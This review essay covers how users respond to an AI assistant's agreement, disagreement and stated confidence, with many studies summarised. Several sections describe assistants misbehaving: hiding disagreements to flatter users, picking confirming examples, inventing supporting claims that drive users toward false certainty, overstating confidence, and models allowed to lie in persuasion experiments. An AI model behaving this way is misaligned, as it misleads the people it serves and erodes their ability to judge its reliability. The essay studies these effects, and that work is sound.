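Hedging fails users who are moderately sure and wrong. The user who is 70% sure keeps A and is right 37% of the time, when switching would have made them right 63% of the time. If the assistant overstates its confidence, this user switches, as they would if it stated its confidence accurately, but they are left 89% sure of an answer that is only 63% likely to be right, and they may skip a check they would otherwise have made. Overstating does the most harm to users who have good reason to be sure. The user who is 90% sure should keep A, but the overstated 95% persuades them to switch, which lowers their chance of being right from 69% to 31%.

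### Whether to disagree, and how firmly

An assistant that always tells users when its answer differs from theirs can still vary how sure it sounds. Which of the user's answers it disagrees with sets the agreement rates a and b, while how sure it sounds affects how often the user switches in response. The uptake of correct disagreement, u, is how often a user who is wrong switches when the assistant rightly disagrees. The uptake of mistaken disagreement, v, is how often a user who is right switches when the assistant wrongly disagrees.

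When an assistant sounds surer about everything, the user tends to accept more of its disagreements, both right ones (u, the share of right disagreements accepted) and wrong ones (v, the share of wrong disagreements accepted). In the running example, the assistant rightly disagrees with the user on 24 questions out of 100 and wrongly on 14. If u and v each rise by ten percentage points, the user gains 2.4 correct answers and loses 1.4, a net gain of one. An assistant that can tell which of its disagreements are more likely to be right can do better by sounding surer about those than about the rest, which raises u and lowers v.

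An assistant chooses both whether to disagree with a user and how confidently to do so, and these choices are easy to confuse when judging sycophancy. Suppose a user believes some leftover rice is safe to eat, and the assistant replies that it could possibly be a problem, though the user may well be right. A researcher counting agreement would record a disagreement, yet the user will probably eat the rice. If the assistant softened its answer only to fit the user's stated view, the answer is sycophantic even though the agreement rate has not changed. Making an assistant more assertive, however, does not fix the cases in which it agrees with the user's mistake.

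### What users infer from a model's answer

Language models have some information about which of their answers are right, but little of it reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

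Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the standard explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

When researchers had models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", participants' estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct rose with each step. These estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Length can therefore act as an unintended signal of confidence.

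Steyvers and colleagues then selected only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation using existing data, since no participant used an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence throughout.

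More recent models have not closed this gap, because the confidence they state is often inflated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the option appeared as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it appeared as the user's. So these models were more confident in an answer when it seemed to be their own, which is the reverse of deferring to the user. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components made stated confidence much better calibrated.

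### Hedges and percentages

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found that hedging helps users only if the hedges fall on the wrong answers. The study's 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place, and the model reported what it had done. They then chose whether to accept the move or question it. Only 36% of the moves were right. In one condition, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answer to add hedges to the model's messages about roughly half of the wrong moves. In another, hedges appeared wherever the model's own reported uncertainty was high.

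The last column shows how often people accepted a right move or questioned a wrong one, with the two rates weighted by the 36% of moves that were right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Responded correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
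| Description, plus hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |

A plain description helped people considerably because it gave them something to check. Well-placed hedges stopped people from accepting many wrong moves but few right ones. The model's own hedges cut acceptance of right moves by 19 points and of wrong moves by only 7. They left people slightly worse off than the description alone, because the model's uncertainty was almost useless for telling which of these moves were right. Participants were judging recordings, so their behavior in a live task is less certain. Without special instructions, the three models that Poelitz and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5, hedged on fewer than 1% of turns.

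The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on advice. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that in this study "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

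Percentages are more precise than hedges, but they have not clearly led to better decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. Participants who saw a bar showing the model's own estimate of its uncertainty were right 62% of the time, against 66% for those who saw no estimate, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bar did not change how often people agreed with the model, but it made them a little less confident in their final answers. When the display shaded words by uncertainty instead, people agreed with the model more often (73% of the time against 67%) but were no more accurate. The researchers suspect that the model's overconfidence is partly to blame, as they had deliberately left its estimates unadjusted.

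Calibrating an AI's stated confidence may not be enough to improve how people use its advice. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) found no significant benefit from replacing raw percentages with calibrated ones in a skin cancer screening task. Presenting the calibrated figures as frequencies among similar cases did help people adjust how much they relied on the AI. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of rain and loan repayment and also found calibration insufficient by itself. People's decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers made the displayed probabilities more extreme, to offset a known tendency to perceive high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. However, the original models were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, so there was little for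 calibration to correct. Following a forecast more closely also doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate.

Stated confidence also seems to matter less when people have other ways to judge the advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended a good deal on the quality of the explanation. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had no explanation to judge, which may be why two words made such a difference.

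An AI's stated confidence can affect how sure users are even when it does not change their answers. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves toward the AI's. Hearing a confident AI therefore improves the calibration of people who are too unsure, but worsens it for people who are already too sure. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people relied too little on an underconfident AI, and so gained less accuracy from its help.

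### Learning to correct for overconfidence

Users could in principle learn that an assistant is right only 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this kind of learning with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, they saw moving dots, an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots, and the AI's confidence. They said whether the AI was right, then found out whether they were correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

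Participants at first accepted 62% of an overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% for an AI whose confidence was not shifted up or down. By the last ten trials the figures were 19% and 18%, so participants had almost entirely corrected for the overconfidence. They also learned to correct for underconfidence. They struggled only when the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of participants in that condition never really learned to use the reversed scale.

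Li and Steyvers describe how people read stated confidence with a formula that uses log odds:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. Someone who took the AI's confidence at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. Participants started with estimated averages of about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, although individuals varied widely. At those averages, a stated 60% comes across as 71%, 80% as 83% and 95% as 93%. A new user would therefore partly discount the overstated 95% but hardly notice a numerical hedge such as 60%. Someone who is 70% sure of A and hears "60%" for B should keep A, but by these estimates would lean very slightly toward B.

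People in this experiment got feedback 50 times in about nine minutes on a single task with a stable pattern. Someone who asks an assistant about leftovers, a contract and a rash in the same week may never find out which answers were right, and the assistant may be overconfident about only one of those subjects.

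## What agreement does to the user's certainty

When an assistant agrees with a user, the user nearly always keeps the same answer and usually becomes more certain of it. Whether the added certainty is justified depends on how the assistant came to agree.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

In the running example, the user is right 70% of the time and an independent assistant 80%. They agree on 62 questions out of 100 and the user is right on 56 of those, so agreement should raise the user's certainty from 70% to 90%.

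Now suppose the assistant hides some of its disagreements by agreeing instead. Write s for the share it hides (suppressed disagreement), and assume that it hides right and wrong disagreements equally often. Then

a = q + s(1 − q)

b = (1 − q) + sq

chance that the user is right when the assistant agrees = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| Disagreements the assistant hides | Agreements per 1,000 questions | User right on those | Certainty that agreement supports |
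|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 560 | 90% |
| A quarter | 715 | 595 | 83% |
| Half | 810 | 630 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

A user who assumes these assistants are all independent will feel 90% sure whenever one agrees. If the assistant hides half its disagreements, the answers it agrees with are right only 78% of the time. If it always agrees, the user learns nothing from its agreement and should still be only 70% sure.

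When an assistant hides some of its disagreements, its agreement becomes weaker evidence that the user is right, but the disagreements it still voices are as informative as before. When it voices a disagreement, the user's first answer has a 37% chance of being right, whether the assistant hides half its disagreements or none.

A user could in principle notice excessive agreement, but only if they knew how often they were right. If a user is right 70% of the time, an independent assistant agrees with them on at most 70% of questions, however accurate it is, so 81% agreement looks suspicious. But if that user thinks they are right 90% of the time, they would take 81% agreement as a sign that the assistant is about 89% accurate.

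Agreement is also slightly weaker evidence that an answer is right when people and AI find the same questions hard. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the human was right in about 85% of the cases where human and AI agreed. The figure would have been 88% if their judgments had been independent and just as accurate.

### Surer, but hardly more accurate

In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue that research on advice has focused too much on people's best guesses. To gauge how sure people were, they also measured how likely people thought every other possible answer was. When a high-quality advisor largely agreed with a person's first answer, the person's confidence rose significantly, even though their best guess barely moved and became hardly any more accurate. If the researchers had looked only at best guesses, these people would have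 seemed to ignore the advice.

An advisor who agrees can't do much to improve the user's answer. The agreement can still be informative, because the user is more likely to be right on questions where the advisor agrees. Soll and colleagues are concerned that agreement can make people more overconfident, since they are typically too sure to begin with.

How agreement affects a user's overconfidence depends on the advisor. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but feels 80% sure. After the independent assistant agrees, they should feel 94% sure and will be right 90% of the time, so their overconfidence shrinks from ten points to four. After an assistant that always agrees does so, they will also feel 94% sure but still be right only 70% of the time, so their overconfidence grows to 24 points.

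Agreement can make people surer of their answers even when it contains no information. In the first experiment of Schultze and colleagues, students became surer when they received advice within about 35–40% of their own answer. They believed the advice came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the task, but a computer had calculated it from their own answer, so its closeness was no evidence that they were right.

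### How well-chosen examples mislead

An assistant can have the same effect without saying "you're right", by choosing which evidence to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for a user who reasons perfectly but does not know that the assistant is selecting the evidence.

The user considers several hypotheses and gives each a probability P(h). They state one of them, choosing each with the probability they give it, and ask the assistant for more evidence. An honest assistant would draw an example d from the real world. The sycophantic one draws an example that would be typical if the stated hypothesis were true. The user takes it for an honest example and applies Bayes' rule:

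new belief in h = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and gives the user's overall expectation of seeing d. It also happens to be the true chance that d appears, because the user states each hypothesis h′ with probability P(h′) and the assistant then draws from it. So when we average the new belief over every example the assistant might send, the true chance of d cancels the denominator:

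average new belief in h = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

This last sum is over all possible examples, whose probabilities under h add up to 1, so on average users end up exactly where they started.

Individual users' beliefs change. Suppose 100 users each think hypothesis X is 70% likely and Y is 30% likely, and that one kind of example appears 60% of the time if X is true and 40% of the time if Y is true. About 70 users state X, and after one selected example their average belief in X rises to 71.0%. Among the 30 who state Y, average belief in X falls to 67.6%. The average over all 100 is still 70%. After many more selected examples, about 70 users are certain of X and 30 are certain of Y, whichever is true. With honest examples, all 100 would have become certain of the true hypothesis.

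The changes in users' beliefs cancel exactly only if users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. Real users probably tend to state their best guess. In that case, all 100 would say X and become sure of it, even if Y were true. The average belief would then change, but it still wouldn't track the truth, because the assistant's examples don't depend on which hypothesis is true.

### The number-rule experiment

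Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants had to discover a rule governing sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two".

Participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another example, and they guessed and rated again. This happened twice, so the chatbot chose only two of the three examples each person saw. All the groups used the same model, but with different instructions. For someone who guessed "goes up by two", a confirming example might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14, both of which obey the true rule. Another group got examples from a fixed list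 of random even numbers, and the default model had no instructions about which examples to choose.

| Examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default model | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

These changes imply that people using the default model were much too sure. Confidence in the random group fell by 57 points, so it must have averaged at least 57% at the start. If the default group started at about the same level, as random assignment should roughly ensure, its members finished at least 62% sure on average, but only 6% of them were right. Because confidence can't start above 100%, the random group finished at most 43% sure on average, and 30% of its members were right.

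The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Confirming examples left people 30 points more confident than disconfirming ones did, a clear difference. They also lowered the discovery rate by 5.7 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The discovery rate with the default model was 8.2 points lower than with disconfirming examples, which was barely significant on a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default and confirming groups had equivalent discovery rates, but they counted any difference up to 11.9 points as equivalent, which is twice the default group's rate.

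The clearest result on discovery is the fivefold difference in discovery rate between the group given random examples and the group using the default model. The comparison was exploratory, and more people in the random group quit before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group). But even if those 16% had all stayed and failed, the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

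Random examples also produced about twice as many discoveries as disconfirming ones. An assistant that looks for ways to contradict the user still chooses its examples based on what the user thinks. A random set of even numbers can rule out several wrong guesses at once, including some the user has not thought of yet. So these results support choosing examples without regard to the user's view more than deliberately contradicting it.

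A fifth group talked to a version that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is no lower than with the default model, which suggests that the choice of examples, rather than the flattering tone, made people less likely to find the rule here.

This puzzle is unusually misleading because every set that fits "even numbers going up by two" also fits the true rule, so confirming examples could never expose the mistake. Confirming examples are more useful when the user's guess is too broad, because some sets that fit the guess will break the rule. In this experiment, every example fit the rule, and participants couldn't propose their own sets to test. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show that people did worse with the default model than they would have alone.

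### Does it help to know?

In Batista and Griffiths's study, the user doesn't know that the assistant selects its examples. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the user does know. They wanted to explain why some people became dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

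In one simulation, a user starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood, and in each of 100 rounds states an opinion drawn from their current beliefs. The chatbot has two facts available, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports what the user just said, even if it has to invent it. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot.

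They then tried two remedies:

- Allowing the chatbot to report only true facts made the problem smaller but did not remove it. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds misled significantly more users than an impartial one did, because it could still choose which truth to tell.
- Warning users also helped. These users knew how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and estimated how sycophantic theirs was as they went along. They were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when it was sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds. Above that the risk fell, because the sycophancy became obvious.

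Even when the chatbot was limited to true facts and users were warned, the risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot once the chatbot was sycophantic in 20% of rounds. A chatbot limited to true facts misled warned users more often than one that could invent them, probably because selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention.

But the remaining risk to warned users is small. A user who starts undecided and has a correct model of the chatbot will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy the user considers possible. This limit follows from Bayes' rule and holds however cleverly the chatbot selects what to say. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very low rate affects many people when a chatbot has a billion users. Still, most of the harm in their simulations falls on users who have an incorrect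 model of the chatbot.

People may not correct for selected agreement even when they are told about the selection. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked participants to estimate the calories in various foods, then showed them three other people's estimates. A heading on the screen said either that the computer had drawn these at random from a pool of 100 or that it had picked the ones closest to the participant's own answer. According to results quoted in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, confidence rose only when participants saw the closest estimates. They then bet on their final answers 58% of the time, against 42% with random estimates, even though their final answers were less accurate. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people notice agreement but neglect the reasons for it.

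The study compared two kinds of advice, so it doesn't show how much the warning helped. The warning was a one-line heading on a screen, but it was about as explicit as a warning can be, and few users of an assistant ever see anything like it.

### Certainty in ordinary conversations

A conversation with an assistant usually contains more than agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's first leaning. On tasks with a correct answer, it still reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14. So people became surer and had better reason to be, which fits the study's broader finding that the chatbot moved decisions slightly away from first leanings.

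This is a reason not to generalize from the number-rule experiment to everything assistants do. In that puzzle, the chatbot could give little information besides examples. In most conversations, an assistant also supplies facts and arguments that the user hadn't considered, and these can outweigh its bias toward agreement. But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be more sycophantic, it raised users' certainty by more and reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

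An assistant that puts accuracy first can leave users less sure. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. It also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, so the pattern is mixed. These questions have no agreed answer, so it is impossible to tell whose confidence was justified.

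### What false certainty costs later

If a user becomes too sure of an answer but doesn't change it, the harm comes only from what they do next or fail to do.

Users may skip a check when an assistant agrees with them. Suppose a mistake would waste an hour of the user's time, and a check that always catches it takes ten minutes. The check is worth making if the chance of a mistake is more than one in six. A user who hears agreement and feels 90% sure will skip it, which is sensible if the assistant is independent. But if the assistant hides half its disagreements, the chance of a mistake is 22%, and skipping the ten-minute check loses the user 13 minutes on average. If the assistant always agrees, the average loss is 18 minutes.

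People also look for fewer opinions after hearing one that agrees with theirs. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, let students estimate the calories in a dish, see one other person's estimate, and then look at as many more as they liked, up to 20. In one experiment, only the first estimate differed systematically. Students looked at 9.8 estimates on average when it was close to their own and 10.7 when it was far from it, and they were surer of their final answer when it was close. In another, where all the estimates were close or all were far, the averages were 7.3 and 8.8. These effects are modest, but looking at another estimate took only a little time. Agreement may more easily deter people from getting a second opinion when they have to book an appointment for it.

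Asking the same assistant again is no substitute for an independent opinion. If the assistant always agrees, a user who asks twice and treats the replies as independent will feel 97% sure of an answer that still has a 70% chance of being right.

False certainty can also make users resist a later correction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants did a hard task with advice from an AI. They were right 37% of the time on their own, and they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. For each extra point of confidence they had before seeing the AI's answer, their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. Confident people may have had better reasons for their answers, so this doesn't prove that confidence caused the resistance. If it did, confidence that an assistant had inflated earlier would have the same effect.

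Even a user who reasons correctly from what they believe can be misled by an assistant that always agrees. Suppose its agreement has raised the user's confidence in an answer from 70% to 90%, and an independent source that is right 80% of the time then disagrees. The user works out that their answer is still 69% likely to be right, and keeps it. Without the assistant's uninformative agreement, they would have put it at 37% and switched.

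## How agreement earns trust and disagreement loses it

Most users seldom find out which of an assistant's answers were right, yet they still form an opinion of how good it is. They always know whether it agreed with them. Agreement is a useful sign of an advisor's quality if the advisor judges independently, but it is misleading if the advisor takes the user's view into account.

### Judging an advisor without feedback

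Suppose a user is 95% sure that the First World War ended in 1918, and an assistant says 1919. The user now has good reason to doubt the assistant, although nobody has confirmed the date. If the user had been only 55% sure, the disagreement would have given them little reason to doubt it. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic: people judge advisors by using their own confidence as a substitute for feedback.

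In its simplest form, the heuristic gives the advisor a credit after every answer. The credit is the chance that the advisor was right, as the user sees it. If c is the user's confidence in their own first answer, then

credit when the advisor agrees = c

credit when the advisor disagrees = 1 − c

estimated accuracy of the advisor = average credit so far

Suppose an assistant has an average credit of 0.60 after ten questions. If it then contradicts an answer the user is 95% sure of, it gets a credit of 0.05 for that question and its average falls to 0.55. If the user is only 55% sure, it gets 0.45 and its average falls only to 0.59. So an assistant loses the most trust when it contradicts an answer the user is sure of, even if the user is wrong and most needs the correction.

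The heuristic works for independent advisors because better ones agree more often with a user who is usually right. For example, a well-calibrated user who is 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest is right 70% of the time. The heuristic gives an independent advisor who is right 80% of the time an average credit of 0.60, and one who is right 60% of the time 0.53. Counting agreements gives 0.62 and 0.54. Both methods rank the advisors correctly but greatly underestimate the better one. Weighting by confidence is more efficient because it ignores agreement on guesses, so the user needs about half as many questions to tell the advisors apart as they would by counting.

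Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, which used independent advisors, fits this account. Participants who were not told whether individual answers were right were still more influenced by advisors who were 80% accurate than by advisors who were 60% accurate.

### When the advice follows the user's view

According to *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), people sometimes share their preliminary conclusions when they ask for advice, even though advice improves accuracy most when advisors form their own judgments. Sharing those conclusions makes the advice less independent, and a sycophantic assistant can then agree with them. The table shows how the same user would judge four assistants.

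| Assistant | Actual accuracy | Agreement rate | Estimate weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, less accurate | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Independent, more accurate | 80% | 62% | 60% |
| As above, but hides half its disagreements | 75% | 81% | 65% |
| Always agrees | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Either method leads the user to rank the most accurate assistant below the two sycophantic ones. Weighting by confidence gives the correct accuracy for the assistant that always agrees, because that assistant is right exactly when the user is. But the user underestimates the accuracy of the others, most of all the independent assistant that is right 80% of the time. An overconfident user would also overestimate the accuracy of the assistant that always agrees.

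### Agreement set against accuracy

In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, 46 participants did the same dot-counting task with four virtual advisors whose answers depended on the participant's. Two of the advisors, shown in the earlier table, were right 80% of the time, but one agreed with the participant 80% of the time and the other 60%. The other two had the same agreement rates but were right only 60% of the time. The advisor with low accuracy and high agreement agreed with 79% of participants' right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

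Half of the participants again heard a tone when their final answer was wrong. At regular intervals, all participants rated each advisor's accuracy, likeability, trustworthiness and influence, and the researchers combined these ratings into one competence score. They again measured actual influence by the change in participants' confidence. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each measure was explained by the advisors' accuracy and agreement.

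| | Competence: accuracy | Competence: agreement | Influence: accuracy | Influence: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 20% | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| Without feedback | No significant effect | 18% | 2% | 6% |

Without feedback, participants thought the agreeing advisors were more competent and did not consistently rate the accurate ones higher. Accurate advisors did have slightly more influence, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05). The agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts this effect because accurate advisors agree more with participants' correct answers, which people tend to be more confident about.

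When participants received feedback, accuracy mattered more, but they still gave agreeing advisors higher ratings and were influenced more by them than by equally accurate advisors who agreed less. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people value agreement for its own sake. Participants may also have misjudged how often each advisor was right, because the feedback tone was about their own final answer and they had to infer from it whether the advisor had been right.

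The third experiment tested whether people really weight agreement by confidence. All three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of trials, so counting agreements could not separate them. They differed only when the participant was right:

- A "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80% of the time if the participant was very sure and 60% if the participant was unsure.
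- An "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse.
- An "unbiased" advisor agreed 70% of the time regardless.

The 23 people without feedback rated the bias-sharing advisor highest and were most influenced by it. The 25 people with feedback rated the anti-bias advisor highest and the bias-sharing one lowest. Their preference was sensible, because an advisor who supports people when they are right but unsure helps them where they need it. The reversal between the two groups is the best-supported result. Without feedback, the bias-sharing advisor scored significantly higher than the unbiased one, which unexpectedly came last, but not significantly higher than the anti-bias one.

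*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found a similar pattern with machine advice. When people had little information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed more often with answers they were confident about.

### Whom people choose to ask

Trust may also affect which advisor people consult. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) tested this in nine experiments with 360 people. Participants first got advice from two virtual advisors in turn, then chose between them for each new question. Some did the dot-counting task and others answered questions about the dates of historical events. The table shows how often they chose the advisor named first in each row.

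| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17% |

Without feedback, people preferred the advisor who agreed with them more. They did not, on average, prefer an agreeing advisor over an accurate one, though *Psychology of advisor choice*, a longer account of these experiments, reports the original prediction that they would. Individuals varied widely, from always choosing the agreeing advisor to always choosing the accurate one. With feedback, people strongly preferred accuracy.

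The lack of a preference is less surprising if people weight agreement by their own confidence. In the dots task, the accurate advisor was right 80% of the time and agreed on 63% of trials. The agreeing advisor agreed on 80% of trials, whether or not the participant was right. Someone who only counted agreements would clearly favor the agreeing advisor. But the user in the earlier example, who was 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest, would estimate the agreeing advisor's accuracy at 62% and the accurate advisor's at 60%. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that people may also find it suspicious when an advisor agrees with answers they are very unsure about.

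If the agreeing advisor had agreed every time, the same user would have estimated its accuracy at 70%. So these experiments do not show that users can resist an extremely sycophantic assistant.

People also seem to undervalue advisors who predictably disagree with them. When Naborn (2023) asked 203 people whom they would contact for an opinion on a new ballot measure, they preferred an advisor who had weakly agreed with them to one who had strongly disagreed. Yet an advisor who reliably disagrees is informative, because people can reverse the recommendation.

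Choosing advisors by trust can prolong people's biases. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated two groups of people with opposite biases. The biases persisted when feedback was rare and people went to the advisors they trusted most, but soon disappeared when people picked advisors at random or got plenty of feedback.

### Assistants that are always wrong

The virtual advisors in these experiments gave only an answer, but an AI assistant can also explain itself. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant when they can talk to it.

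In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to argue for and allowed the AI models to lie. On the first four questions, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. Each advisor agreed with the participant on two of these four questions and disagreed on the other two, and always disagreed on the fifth.

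- **Experiment 1** (123 students) used GPT-4.5 and told participants the right answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, and the model argued for the right answer about half the time.
- **Experiment 2** (128 students) was the same but gave no feedback.
- **Experiment 3** (420 students) randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Some had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer. The fifth question was the one they had been most confidently right about, so the AI was always wrong.
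- **Experiment 4** (386 adults, 263 of them making decisions) compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Everyone making decisions got feedback. They had been about 90% sure of their answer to the fifth question, and the advisor was right about half the time.

The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question, depending on how the advisor had performed on the first four.

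| Experiment and type of advice | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

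People learned to distrust the unhelpful AI only if they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. In experiment 3, the gap between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the unhelpful model.

Every participant who switched answers in experiment 3 gave up a right answer, so all its figures measure uptake of mistaken disagreement (v). Feedback cut v from 48% to 21% for the unhelpful model, but for the helpful model v was higher with feedback (67%) than without it (38%). People who had learned that the model was reliable were easier to mislead when it later argued for something false.

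Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint (42% against 17% overall in experiment 3), and AI advisors were more persuasive than human ones. Across all conversations in experiment 4, people ended up with the advisor's assigned answer 83% of the time when the advisor was an AI and 65% when it was human. Those figures include people who already agreed with the advisor. When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, the gap was wider, at 83% to 50%. The human advisors had to argue for answers they often didn't believe, and they wrote much shorter messages. Even when assigned the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. A good record helped the AI considerably but made no significant difference for the human advisors, perhaps because the humans' explanations were less convincing.

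People did notice some of the AI's false claims. In the conversations without feedback in experiment 3, when the AI disagreed with them on the first four questions, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they did not later distrust the AI that had made the false claims. The agreement-in-confidence heuristic could explain this, because the helpful and unhelpful models agreed with participants equally often, on questions where participants were similarly confident. People using the heuristic would therefore trust both models about equally. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this design may have removed the clue people normally use.

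Outside the laboratory, users would probably notice if an independent assistant was always wrong, because it would contradict them on everything they knew well. The results are more worrying for sycophantic assistants, because participants failed to learn from the arguments alone when agreement was uninformative, and a sycophantic assistant makes agreement misleading.

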